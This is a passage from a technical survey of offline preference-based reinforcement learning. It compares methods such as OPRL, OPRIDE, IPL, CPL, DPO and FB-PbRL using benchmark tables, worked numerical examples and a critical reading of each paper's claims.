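Before testing OPRL, Shin and colleagues checked whether D4RL, the standard benchmark of recorded datasets, could be used to distinguish good rewards from bad ones. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the average reward in the dataset, and trained policies as usual. The table shows the AWR policies' average scores on the true reward over three runs.

| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
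|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper-random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Maze2D-Umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
| Maze2D-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

For the two robots, "medium" means that a partly trained policy produced the recordings. In Maze2D, where the agent pushes a ball to a target, "medium" refers to the size of the maze.

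A constant reward worked slightly better than the true one on Hopper-medium, but on Maze2D-medium it lowered the score from 134.6 to about 30, which is worse than moving at random.

When all rewards are zero, every return and every average is zero, so each recorded action gets a weight of $e^0 = 1$. AWR then becomes *behavioural cloning*, which is imitation of the recordings. Imitating recordings of a robot that hops fairly well produces a policy that does the same. The Maze2D recordings show a ball travelling to random places, so imitating them does not take the ball to the target.

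A constant positive reward also teaches Hopper to stay up, because a run ends early if Hopper falls. Shin and colleagues point out that early endings reveal information about the task, and the scores are consistent with this. On recordings of random Hopper movements, the constant reward scored 130 and the zero reward scored 29. The two rewards gave similar results on HalfCheetah, where all runs last equally long.

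How much the reward matters also depends on the algorithm. On another HalfCheetah dataset, which contains experience from throughout a policy's training, replacing the true reward with a constant lowered AWR's score from 4,138 to 3,935. The same change lowered the score of conservative Q-learning (CQL), which reduces the estimated value of actions outside the recordings, from 5,603 to 1,145.

Shin and colleagues conclude that recordings of experts make a reward unnecessary. Their AWR results are poor evidence for this, because AWR scored only 468 on the expert HalfCheetah data even with the true reward, far below its score on the medium data, so removing the reward could not lower its score much. Their results with BEAR, a third algorithm, are more convincing: on the expert data, it scored 11,329 with the true reward and 10,628 with every reward set to zero.

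### The survival instinct

Behavioural cloning explains why zero rewards can work, but not why negated rewards sometimes do. Negating the rewards would make AWR give the most weight to the worst recorded actions. Yet *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that offline algorithms learned safe and effective policies from the negative of the true reward on many benchmark datasets.

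The explanation concerns *pessimism*, which means assuming that anything the recordings don't cover is bad. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and the lowest possible reward is −1 per step. A pessimistic algorithm might value leaving the recorded situations at −100. If the true reward for competent behaviour is 0.6 per step, the negated reward is −0.6 and competent behaviour totals −60. That is better than −100, so the agent stays where it has data. Li calls this incentive a survival instinct. If the people who made the recordings mostly stopped when something went wrong, the only way to stay within the data for a long time is to behave well.

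Li proves that under certain conditions on the data, an offline algorithm can learn a nearly optimal and safe policy from any reward in a given class, even if the class does not contain the true reward. A designer could deliberately choose recordings that steer the agent towards good behaviour, so that an imperfect reward does less damage. For research on preferences, though, the effect is a problem, because a high score on such a dataset does not show that the agent learned anything from the labels unless the researchers also report the score of an agent trained without them.

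### OPRL's scores

Shin and colleagues selected five datasets on which removing the reward lowered the score by at least 20 per cent, by a measure that accounts for how well a random policy does. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the work, set the threshold at 25 per cent. In the main experiments, a program supplied the labels by comparing true returns.

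Scores in the next table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets 100. The first column of scores gives the result for the zero or constant reward, whichever did better, converted to the same scale.

| Dataset | No learned reward | Random questions | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 13 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
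| Maze2D-medium | −11 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 80 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Flow-merge | −73 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen-complete | 75 | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

The best evidence that the learned reward helped comes from the two mazes and Flow-merge, a task about directing traffic where a motorway merges. On the other two datasets, the agent already scored 75 or 80 without the learned reward.

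In the smaller maze, after 15 comparisons, five chosen at random and ten by disagreement, the policy came close to one trained on the true reward for all one million recorded steps. Fifteen comparisons were not enough in the larger maze, and Shin and colleagues suspect that comparing paths is an inefficient way to communicate a destination. For HalfCheetah, whose state has 17 entries instead of four, they started with 50 comparisons and added ten per round.

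In the paper's table, the policy for Flow-merge scored 110.1 with random questions and 89.0 with questions chosen by ensemble disagreement, although the paper states that disagreement beat random choice on all five tasks. Disagreement did produce a more accurate reward model on Flow-merge. After ten rounds, that model predicted 88 per cent of unseen comparisons correctly, against 84 per cent for random questions. A reward model can therefore predict more labels correctly and still lead to a worse policy.

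The advantage on the other tasks is also uncertain, because each score averages only three runs. Shin and colleagues repeated the analysis with an average that weights the middle run four times as heavily as each of the others. Disagreement's lead over random choice on Maze2D-medium then shrank from 14.8 points to 0.8. When they trained the policies with CQL instead of AWR, random choice scored higher than disagreement in both mazes, 87.0 to 54.8 in the smaller one and 41.1 to 33.1 in the larger. The results seem to support the claim that a few comparisons can be enough more strongly than the claim that disagreement is the best way to choose them.

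### Behaviour missing from the recordings

OPRL can also teach behaviour that no recording shows in full. In one experiment, the recordings showed a ball moving between random points in an open maze, and no segment contained a complete orbit. One of the researchers compared clips and preferred those where the ball moved anticlockwise. The trained policy made the ball circle the maze indefinitely.

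This works because the reward model scores each step separately. One recording may happen to go the right way along the top wall, and another along the left wall. The policy learns the favoured direction in each place, and following those directions in turn completes the orbit. The recordings must still contain every part of the orbit. If the ball had never moved left along the top wall, the policy could not have learned to do so from any preference labels.

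Similarly, an agent learned from 25 comparisons to reach a target by a longer route that avoided a forbidden region. Another test used 1,000 recordings, each 200 steps long, of random movements of a pole on a cart. The pole was upright and in view for an average of 23 steps per recording, and for 111 steps under the policy that OPRL trained to balance it. When the aim was to spin the pole anticlockwise, the average number of steps it spent doing so rose from 72 to 190.

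In a pilot study, six people each answered 100 random questions about the larger maze in advance, because the ensemble couldn't retrain quickly enough between answers. The software then used 15 of each person's labels. Policies from individual participants scored 117 on average when the software picked the labels by disagreement and 120 when it picked them at random, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. With all 600 labels to pick from, selection by disagreement scored 122.6 and random selection 122.5. Shin and colleagues suggest that a pool of 100 is too small for selection to help much. All six participants also taught the orbit successfully. A policy trained on 15 of the program's labels scored about 122 in the larger maze, so the study, though small, suggests that people can replace the program on simple tasks like these.

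### Judging a policy by its lower bound

OPRL discourages actions outside the recordings, but it uses the learned rewards as if they were correct. This is risky with few labels, because maximising an estimate tends to select options whose estimates are too high.

For example, suppose people compare behaviour A with a reference behaviour 400 times and prefer A 292 times. They compare B with the reference only four times and prefer B three times. If the reference scores zero, the Bradley-Terry estimates are 0.99 for A and 1.10 for B, so an agent that maximises the estimated reward chooses B. The standard errors are 0.11 for A and 1.15 for B. Subtracting two standard errors gives lower bounds of 0.77 for A and −1.21 for B, so an agent that maximises the lower bound chooses A.

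The risk grows with the number of rarely compared options. Suppose 20 behaviours are exactly as good as the reference and each is compared with it four times. At least one will almost certainly win three or more of its four comparisons and so appear as good as B. An agent that picks the behaviour with the highest estimate will probably choose one that was just lucky.

The general rule is to keep the set $\mathcal{C}$ of all reward functions that fit the labels reasonably well, and choose the policy that looks best under the least favourable of them:

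$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal{C}} \big[J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Subtracting the return of a reference policy is necessary because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses this for tasks with a single choice per situation. It proves that a policy that maximises the maximum-likelihood reward can fail in cases where a pessimistic policy learns at a nearly optimal rate, if the data meet a coverage condition. More labels of the same kind might not help the first policy, because it may favour an option that the comparisons hardly cover.

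### What the recordings must cover

Pessimism reduces how much the recordings have to contain. *Full coverage* means that they include everything any policy might do, which is rarely realistic. *Partial coverage*, as *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) explains, requires only that they cover the states and actions of one good policy, called the comparator. The guarantee is only that the learned policy should do about as well as the comparator, so it might miss a better policy that the recordings don't show.

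Theorists measure coverage with a *concentrability coefficient*. In its simplest form, this is the largest ratio between how often the comparator takes an action in a state and how often it appears in the recordings. If the comparator pushes off in a certain state 20 per cent of the time and the recordings contain this 2 per cent of the time, the ratio for that state and action is 10.

With preference labels, the ratio for single steps may make coverage look better than it is. Suppose a task has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and the recordings contain the right action half the time at each step. The ratio is 2 at every step, but only one recording in 1,024 contains the right action at all ten, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces a coefficient for comparisons of trajectories and gives a guarantee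 under partial coverage. It also proves lower bounds showing that its stronger condition is necessary, unlike in ordinary offline learning, where every step comes with a reward. If people compare individual actions instead, coverage of pairs of state-action combinations is enough.

The 2023 analysis allows a reward that belongs to a trajectory as a whole. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain a more favourable result by assuming that the score is a sum of step rewards and that all the trajectories are independent runs of one policy. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

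1. Find a reward function and a value function that make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the recordings, with penalties for contradicting the labels or each other.
2. Shift the policy towards actions with higher values.

They first suppose that each trajectory comes with a noisy measurement of its total return. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the comparator, the number of trajectories needed is, apart from logarithmic factors, of the order of

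$$\frac{H^4 C}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ is the ratio for single steps. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on $H$ and $\varepsilon$. The best known lower bound when every step has its own reward grows with $H^3$. Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplies the required data by 16 instead of 8. The extra cost comes only from combining $H$ rewards into one label, since it appears even in a simple chain of states with two actions and no randomness in the transitions.

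Replacing the measurements with Bradley-Terry comparisons leaves the leading part of the bound unchanged, up to constants that depend on the range of returns. Those constants could be large for long trajectories, because two returns can differ so much that it is nearly certain which one will be preferred, and the comparison then provides little information about the size of the difference. This is another reason to use short clips.

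The assumption that a trajectory's reward is the sum of its steps' rewards is also important. Ren and Xie consider tasks in which a trajectory succeeds only if every step does, and the label records only the overall result. For some such tasks with 20 steps, any offline method needs more than 260,000 trajectories to guarantee an average success rate within 12.5 percentage points of the best, even though the ratio for single steps is at most 2. Almost every recorded trajectory fails, and the label doesn't show which step caused the failure.

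### OPRIDE: ten questions about the best policy

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims to make better use of a very small number of labels. It objects that some of OPRL's questions concern parts of the reward that don't affect the best policy, such as which of two dead ends is worse. This is the usual objection to choosing questions by information gain.

OPRIDE therefore trains a value function for each reward model in its ensemble. A value function estimates the long-term return, so it takes account of what comes after the clip. If $V_i(\tau)$ is the value that function $i$ gives to clip $\tau$, the method looks for the pair of clips that maximises

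$$\big|\big(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\big)-\big(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\big)\big|.$$

Suppose two value functions give the first clip values of 5 and 1, and the second clip values of 2 and 4. The formula gives $|4-(-2)| = 6$, because one function scores the first clip 3 higher than the second and the other scores it 3 lower. If both clips had values of 5 and 1, the formula would give zero, because the functions would differ only in overall level, which comparing the two clips cannot determine.

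Unusually, the method applies pessimism through the discount factor, which it lowers where the value estimates vary most, typically to 0.7 for the most uncertain 30 per cent of steps. A next state with an estimated value of 50 then contributes 35 to the current estimate, instead of the 49.5 it would contribute with a normal factor of 0.99. This is cautious only when future values are positive, because with negative values a lower factor would make uncertain steps look better. Yang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, but comparisons don't determine the level of the reward.

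They compared OPRIDE with OPRL and other methods on simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, using ten comparisons of 50-step clips per task and five runs. On the ten tasks in the main results, they report an average score of 65.3 for OPRIDE and 30.4 for OPRL, although OPRIDE's individual scores average 67.3. On six datasets of a four-legged robot, recorded in three mazes, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and OPRL averaged 27.1. OPRIDE had the highest score outright on 18 of the 24 Meta-World tasks in the full results.

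To check for the survival instinct, Yang and colleagues also trained policies on zero and negated rewards for seven of the tasks. The table compares the results with those of OPRL, OPRIDE and Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), an earlier method for choosing informative questions.

| Task | Zero reward | Negated reward | OPRL | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee-push | 7.6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 42.0 | 59.4 |
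| Disassemble | 9.3 | 10.1 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 26.6 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 4.6 | 10.6 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| Push-wall | 81.9 | 17.6 | 7.4 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 44.0 | 34.3 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 24.9 | 6.8 | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Average | 36.7 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 45.7 | 60.2 |

OPRIDE is the only method here that beat the zero reward on every task, though by less than two points on push. OPRL scored below the zero reward on six of the seven tasks. With ten labels, a badly estimated reward can evidently be worse than a zero reward, so doubling OPRL's score is a weaker result than it sounds.

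The figures for push may be unreliable. The offline algorithm in these experiments, implicit Q-learning, weights recorded actions in the same way as AWR, so training with a zero reward should again amount to behavioural cloning. But another table in the paper gives behavioural cloning a score of 1.2 on push, compared with 57.5 for the zero reward. Only 5 per cent of the recordings came from a program written to perform the task, and the rest consisted mostly of random actions, so 1.2 seems more plausible for plain imitation.

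Further experiments on seven tasks separate the effects of the two changes. The averages below come from the individual task scores.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Preference Transformer | 45.8 |
| With the lower discount, random questions | 58.1 |
| With the lower discount, reward disagreement | 56.8 |
| With the lower discount, value differences (OPRIDE) | 83.5 |

Choosing questions by reward disagreement was no better than choosing them at random, which adds to the doubts about OPRL's conclusion. Most of OPRIDE's gain came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, where the value-based questions raised the score by roughly 50 to 70 points compared with either alternative.

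The benefit of using more than ten comparisons varied by task. The score for hammering rose from 50 with ten comparisons to 76 with 20 and 80 with 100, while extra comparisons made little difference for coffee-push.

Yang and colleagues also bound how far an idealised version of the method falls short of the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{N(1-\gamma)^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa d}{K(1-\gamma)}},$$

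where $N$ is the size of the recorded dataset, $K$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ measures how complex the reward can be, and $\kappa$ is larger when some comparisons are very one-sided. The first term shrinks as the recordings grow and the second as the labels do. Restricting the questions to recorded clips adds a third term, which also shrinks with $N$.

Yang and colleagues say that the bound agrees with their finding that about ten questions are usually sufficient. The bound does show that recordings reduce the need for labels, because they already contain information about how the environment works. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ the highest possible return is 100, and for ten questions the second term exceeds 100 once $d$ is above 250, even with $\kappa$ at its minimum of 4. A neural network could easily be that complex. The success with ten labels is probably due more to the recordings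 and to how closely offline algorithms tend to stay to them.

### Labels from people

The Meta-World labels were synthetic, but Yang and colleagues also tested OPRIDE on five Atari games with labels from 15 people who had gaming experience. Each person made 50 comparisons per game, which gave 750 labels per game instead of ten. OPRIDE scored highest on all five games, with 257 points on *Breakout* against 126 for OPRL and 154 for IDRL. The results don't include a policy trained with a zero reward, so we can't tell how much of each score came from the recordings alone.

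Recorded data make it easier to study human labels on a larger scale, because several research groups can use the same labels on the same recordings. In online learning, the clips depend on what a particular agent does. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) provides a labelling platform that supports several kinds of feedback, along with datasets of labels from a large number of crowd workers and baseline results for standard offline algorithms. Its large-scale experiments cover only comparisons, and the paper acknowledges that it does not analyse human irrationality in depth. The datasets let researchers replace the perfect synthetic judge with real people, but a high score on them still needs to be compared with the score obtained using zero rewards.

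Some offline methods train the policy directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward network. Others use a learned dynamics model to generate clips that are not in the recordings.

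## Learning a policy from comparisons without a separate reward network

Two-stage methods train up to four networks: a reward model, one or two networks that estimate returns, and a policy. Errors in the reward model carry over to the estimated returns and then to the policy. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) points out that the reward network is redundant, because a value function already implies a reward. A policy also implies a reward under suitable assumptions. If we put the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, we can train the value function or the policy directly on the comparisons.

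*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives two reasons to learn a policy without a separate reward network: reinforcement learning on a learned reward is computationally difficult, and people may not judge clips by their summed reward. Removing the reward network addresses only the first problem, unless the method also changes the model of how people choose.

### A reward implied by a value function

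Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return that an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy, and let $V(s')$ be the return it can expect from the next state $s'$. The Bellman equation links them:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

Inverse preference learning (IPL) rearranges this to get the reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')].$$

If an action has a value of 5 and leads to a state worth 4, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ its implied reward is 1.04. For a fixed policy, each value function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so nothing is lost by learning $Q$ instead of $r$. Training has three parts:

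1. Adjust $Q$ so that the sums of $r_Q$ over the clips explain the labels under the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
2. Update $V$ from $Q$ with an offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the unlabelled recordings as well. This moves the values towards those of the best policy. Alternate with step 1 until both settle.
3. Train a policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each the weight $e^{(Q-V)/\alpha}$, much as advantage-weighted regression does.

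The loss also needs a penalty on the squared implied rewards. Adding 0.1 to every reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it raises every value by 10, so without the penalty the values could keep growing during training. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score on one Hopper dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4. The penalty determines the constant by keeping rewards close to zero, but this choice is a convention and could favour the wrong behaviour in tasks where runs can end early.

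### An advantage implied by a policy

In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) also remove the value function. They assume that people judge clips by regret, which predicted choices in a grid world better than summed reward did. A clip's score is then the sum of its actions' advantages.

They also assume that the best policy maximises its return plus a bonus for varied actions, with $\alpha$ setting the size of the bonus. In that case, the policy's probabilities and the advantages determine each other:

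$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi^*(a\mid s).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, actions with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have advantages of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) therefore gives a clip the score

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \ln \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

and puts the difference between two scores into the logistic function. Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other clip. Only the policy needs a network.

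This also solves a problem with treating advantages as rewards. In the maze, adding 2 to every advantage left the comparisons unchanged but taught the robot to stand still. Under CPL, adding 2 would multiply every probability by $e^{2/\alpha}$, so the probabilities would no longer sum to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL would learn the best policy from unlimited comparisons made according to the regret model.

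Limited comparisons can leave the policy undetermined. In an example from the same paper, a state has three actions, and people compare only the first two, choosing each equally often. Policies with probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both fit the data perfectly, although the second usually takes the action nobody has judged. CPL therefore multiplies the losing clip's score by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so training favours actions that appear in the data.

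### Direct preference optimization as the one-step case

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 to train language models. The prompt $x$ is the state, the whole response $y$ is a single action, and nothing follows it. The policy should earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model $\mu$, usually the model before preference training. The best policy under this trade-off is

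$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \mu(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-V(x))/\alpha},$$

where $V(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\alpha$ sets the cost of moving away from the reference. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \ln \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} + V(x).$$

Calculating $V(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so $V(x)$ cancels. The loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ is

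$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \alpha \ln \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\mu(y^+\mid x)} - \alpha \ln \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\mu(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the reference model gives response A a probability of 0.2 and response B a probability of 0.4, and a person prefers A. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Later the policy gives each response a probability of 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and leaving out $V(x)$, the implied rewards are

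$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.2} = 0.203 \quad\text{for A}, \qquad 0.5 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} = -0.144 \quad\text{for B}.$$

The difference is 0.347, so the model now predicts that the person will choose A with probability 0.586, and the loss is 0.535. The policy is no more likely to write A than B, but A's implied reward is higher because its probability has risen relative to the reference.

If people chose A over B 73 per cent of the time, the reward gap would be 1 and the odds of A against B would have to rise by a factor of $e^{1/\alpha}$. Starting from 1:2, the odds would rise to 3.7:1 with $\alpha = 0.5$ and to about 11,000:1 with $\alpha = 0.1$. If the pair has only one label, as is usual, the loss keeps falling as the odds increase, without limit on the odds.

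The loss also depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. It would be the same if each response had probability 0.03 instead of 0.3, even though the remaining 0.94 would then go to responses that nobody compared.

IPL leads to the same loss, because the implied reward is just $Q$ when there is no next state. Hejna and colleagues also give a version of CPL that extends DPO to several steps by dividing each action's probability by that of a reference policy. The three methods differ in what they train and how they score each step.

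| Method | Network trained on the labels | Score of one step |
|---|---|---|
| IPL | Value function | $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ |
| CPL | Policy | $\alpha\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ |
| DPO | Policy | $\alpha\ln\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)\big)$ |

### Scores against two-stage methods

IPL and CPL have both been tested on the human labels that Kim and colleagues collected for their Preference Transformer, which cover recordings of Hopper and of Walker, a two-legged robot. Each "replay" dataset, which holds experience from throughout a policy's training, has 500 comparisons. Each "expert" dataset, which mixes medium and expert behaviour, has 100. In the table, each group of three columns comes from one paper, and "reward network" means an ordinary two-stage method.

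| Dataset | Reward network | Preference Transformer | IPL | Reward network | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replay | 70.2 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 103.0 | 69.0 | 74.5 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Walker, replay | 68.8 | 71.3 | 59.9 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Walker, expert | 109.1 | 110.1 | 108.5 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Average | 87.8 | 83.7 | 79.1 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 84.8 |

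These scores are weak evidence that removing the reward network improves the policy. The Preference Transformer's score on the Hopper expert data is 69.0 in one paper and 86.7 in the other, a gap as large as many of the differences between methods. No column shows a policy trained with zero reward, so the survival instinct may account for part of every score.

Hejna and Sadigh also tested IPL on four datasets of a robot arm lifting or moving objects. They report that IPL equalled or beat their own reward network on six of the eight datasets, counting slightly lower scores as equal. The reward network had the higher average score on six of the eight. IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2 for the reward network.

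Careful tuning had a larger effect than the choice of method. On the same eight datasets, Kim and colleagues' version of the reward network averaged 67.6. Hejna and Sadigh tuned their version carefully and trained it on randomly shortened clips, and it averaged 83.7.

IPL didn't clearly save labels either. The next table gives average success rates on five simulated robot-arm tasks with synthetic labels.

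| Comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward network | 44.0 | 48.1 | 46.3 | 60.3 |
| IPL | 40.7 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 62.6 |

IPL's main advantage is simplicity, since it has one fewer network to tune. It has a tenth as many parameters as the Preference Transformer, but only a fifth fewer than the ordinary two-stage method. Its main weakness is that the implied reward and the policy both change throughout training, which made learning unstable on some datasets.

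Hejna and colleagues ran their main tests on six robot-arm tasks. They recorded policies that succeeded about half the time, cut the recordings into 64-step clips and generated labels from each clip's regret, as estimated by an agent that had mastered the task. With 10,000 comparisons of 20,000 clips, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks when learning from the robot's state. When learning from camera images, it did about as well as the two-stage method on most tasks. Training from images took 10.2 hours and 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for the two-stage method.

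CPL did better still when the program compared every pair among 2,500 clips, producing about 3.1 million labels. A perfectly consistent person could produce the same ranking by sorting the clips, but would still need nearly 25,000 comparisons. The labels also followed the regret model that CPL assumes, though this may not have put the two-stage method at much of a disadvantage, since maximising advantages leads to the same best policy.

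With human labels, CPL needed a second network. The 100 or 500 comparisons were too few, so Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict which of two whole clips the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs. They suspect CPL did badly on the Walker replay data because one person labelled it by a fixed set of rules, which may not have matched the regret model.

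### What a separate reward makes possible

A reward network can score recordings that nobody has compared, as in OPRL and PEBBLE. CPL's loss applies only to compared clips, so using other recordings requires an addition such as the preference predictor above. IPL, by contrast, also uses unlabelled recordings to learn its value function.

A separate reward is also easier to inspect. An engineer can plot it against the robot's speed or height to see whether it rewards the wrong thing. With CPL, the engineer can read the log-probability of an action, but this depends on both what the person wants and how the environment works. If somebody blocks a corridor in the maze, a reward of −1 per step remains correct, but the learned advantages would still be highest for walking towards the blockage, because that used to be the shortest way out.

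For the same reason, a reward is easier to reuse with another policy or robot. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, also note that an explicit reward works with any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm and that a designer can add a known task reward to it. These are good reasons to keep a reward network when the robot or its surroundings are likely to change. If the task and data are fixed, a direct method may be simpler.

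### OPPO and learned embeddings of behaviour

Kang and colleagues took a different route in 2023 with offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO), which doesn't derive a reward from a policy or a value function. It has three parts:

1. An encoder turns each recorded trajectory into an embedding.
2. A policy learns to reproduce the actions in a trajectory when it receives that trajectory's embedding as an extra input.
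3. The preference labels determine a target embedding, which training moves towards the preferred trajectories and away from the others.

To use the policy, OPPO gives it the target embedding. For example, if fast and slow walks have embeddings in different regions, a person's preference for fast walks will move the target towards the fast region, and the policy will walk as it learned to from recordings of fast walks. This avoids estimating returns, but the policy still learns by imitation, so it probably needs recordings of something close to the desired behaviour.

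### Learning how the environment works before seeing any preferences

An algorithm can learn a good deal from unlabelled recordings before anyone compares anything. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, begin by learning where each policy will take the agent. Let $M(s,a;s',a')$ be the expected number of future visits to state $s'$ with action $a'$, with later visits counting for less. The value of an action is then

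$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M(s,a;s',a')\,r(s',a').$$

If a policy will make 5 discounted visits to a goal and 2 to a puddle, a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the puddle gives it a value of 3. Changing the puddle's reward to −3 changes the value to −1, without relearning the visits.

The method, FB-PbRL, approximates $M$ as the product of two lists of numbers, $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$. The vector $z$, typically a few hundred numbers long, describes a task. Pre-training uses many random values of $z$ and produces a policy for each one. Then the labels only have to find the right $z$. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features in $B$, and the features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, then

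$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z^\top(\bar B(\sigma^1)-\bar B(\sigma^2))}},$$

where $\bar B(\sigma)$ is the average of the features over a clip. This is the logistic regression on features from the early part of the Bradley-Terry story, except that the features come from pre-training instead of a designer. Yang and colleagues describe the method as having no reward model, but $z$ is in effect the weight vector of a linear reward.

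The final version replaces the product in the exponent with cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1. The predicted probability therefore can't exceed 88 per cent, which may limit how strongly any one label affects $z$. The method also keeps training $F$ and $B$ during the search, because searching with fixed features often produced a $z$ far from the embeddings of the labelled clips.

The main tests cover 16 simulated tasks and use recordings of an agent that explored without a reward. Yang and colleagues chose these recordings instead of the usual D4RL datasets to avoid the survival instinct. Each task had 2,000 synthetic comparisons, and each row of the table gives the average return over four tasks. OPRL, the two-stage method, could select which pairs to have compared.

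| Domain | OPPO | OPRL | FB-PbRL, search only | FB-PbRL, with further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 250.7 | 276.4 | 423.7 | 621.8 |
| Walker | 247.5 | 253.8 | 533.4 | 762.9 |
| Quadruped | 569.3 | 631.1 | 663.4 | 846.9 |
| Point mass | 24.2 | 337.5 | 69.1 | 570.9 |

Most of this gain seems to come from pre-training, not from the absence of a reward model. With the same pre-trained features, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward network averaged 537 on Cheetah, 601 on Walker and 714 on Quadruped. These scores are lower than FB-PbRL's but well above OPRL's, especially on Cheetah and Walker.

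On the four Quadruped tasks, reducing the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the method's score by only about 10 per cent. The method still depends on what the recordings cover. In the point-mass domain, where the agent moves to one of four corners, the method scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right, which rarely appears in the recordings.

With human labels, the advantage was smaller. On a button-pressing task, the method scored 71.2, against 70.0 for LiRE, which learns a reward from ranked lists. On two tasks where a robot hand turns a pen, it scored 70.2 and 89.0, against 76.3 and 75.1 for DPPO, another method without a reward model.

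### Transferring preferences between tasks

In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collect no labels on the new task. They instead collect 100 human comparisons on each of several related tasks. They also keep a reward network, so the method reduces labelling but still requires reward learning.

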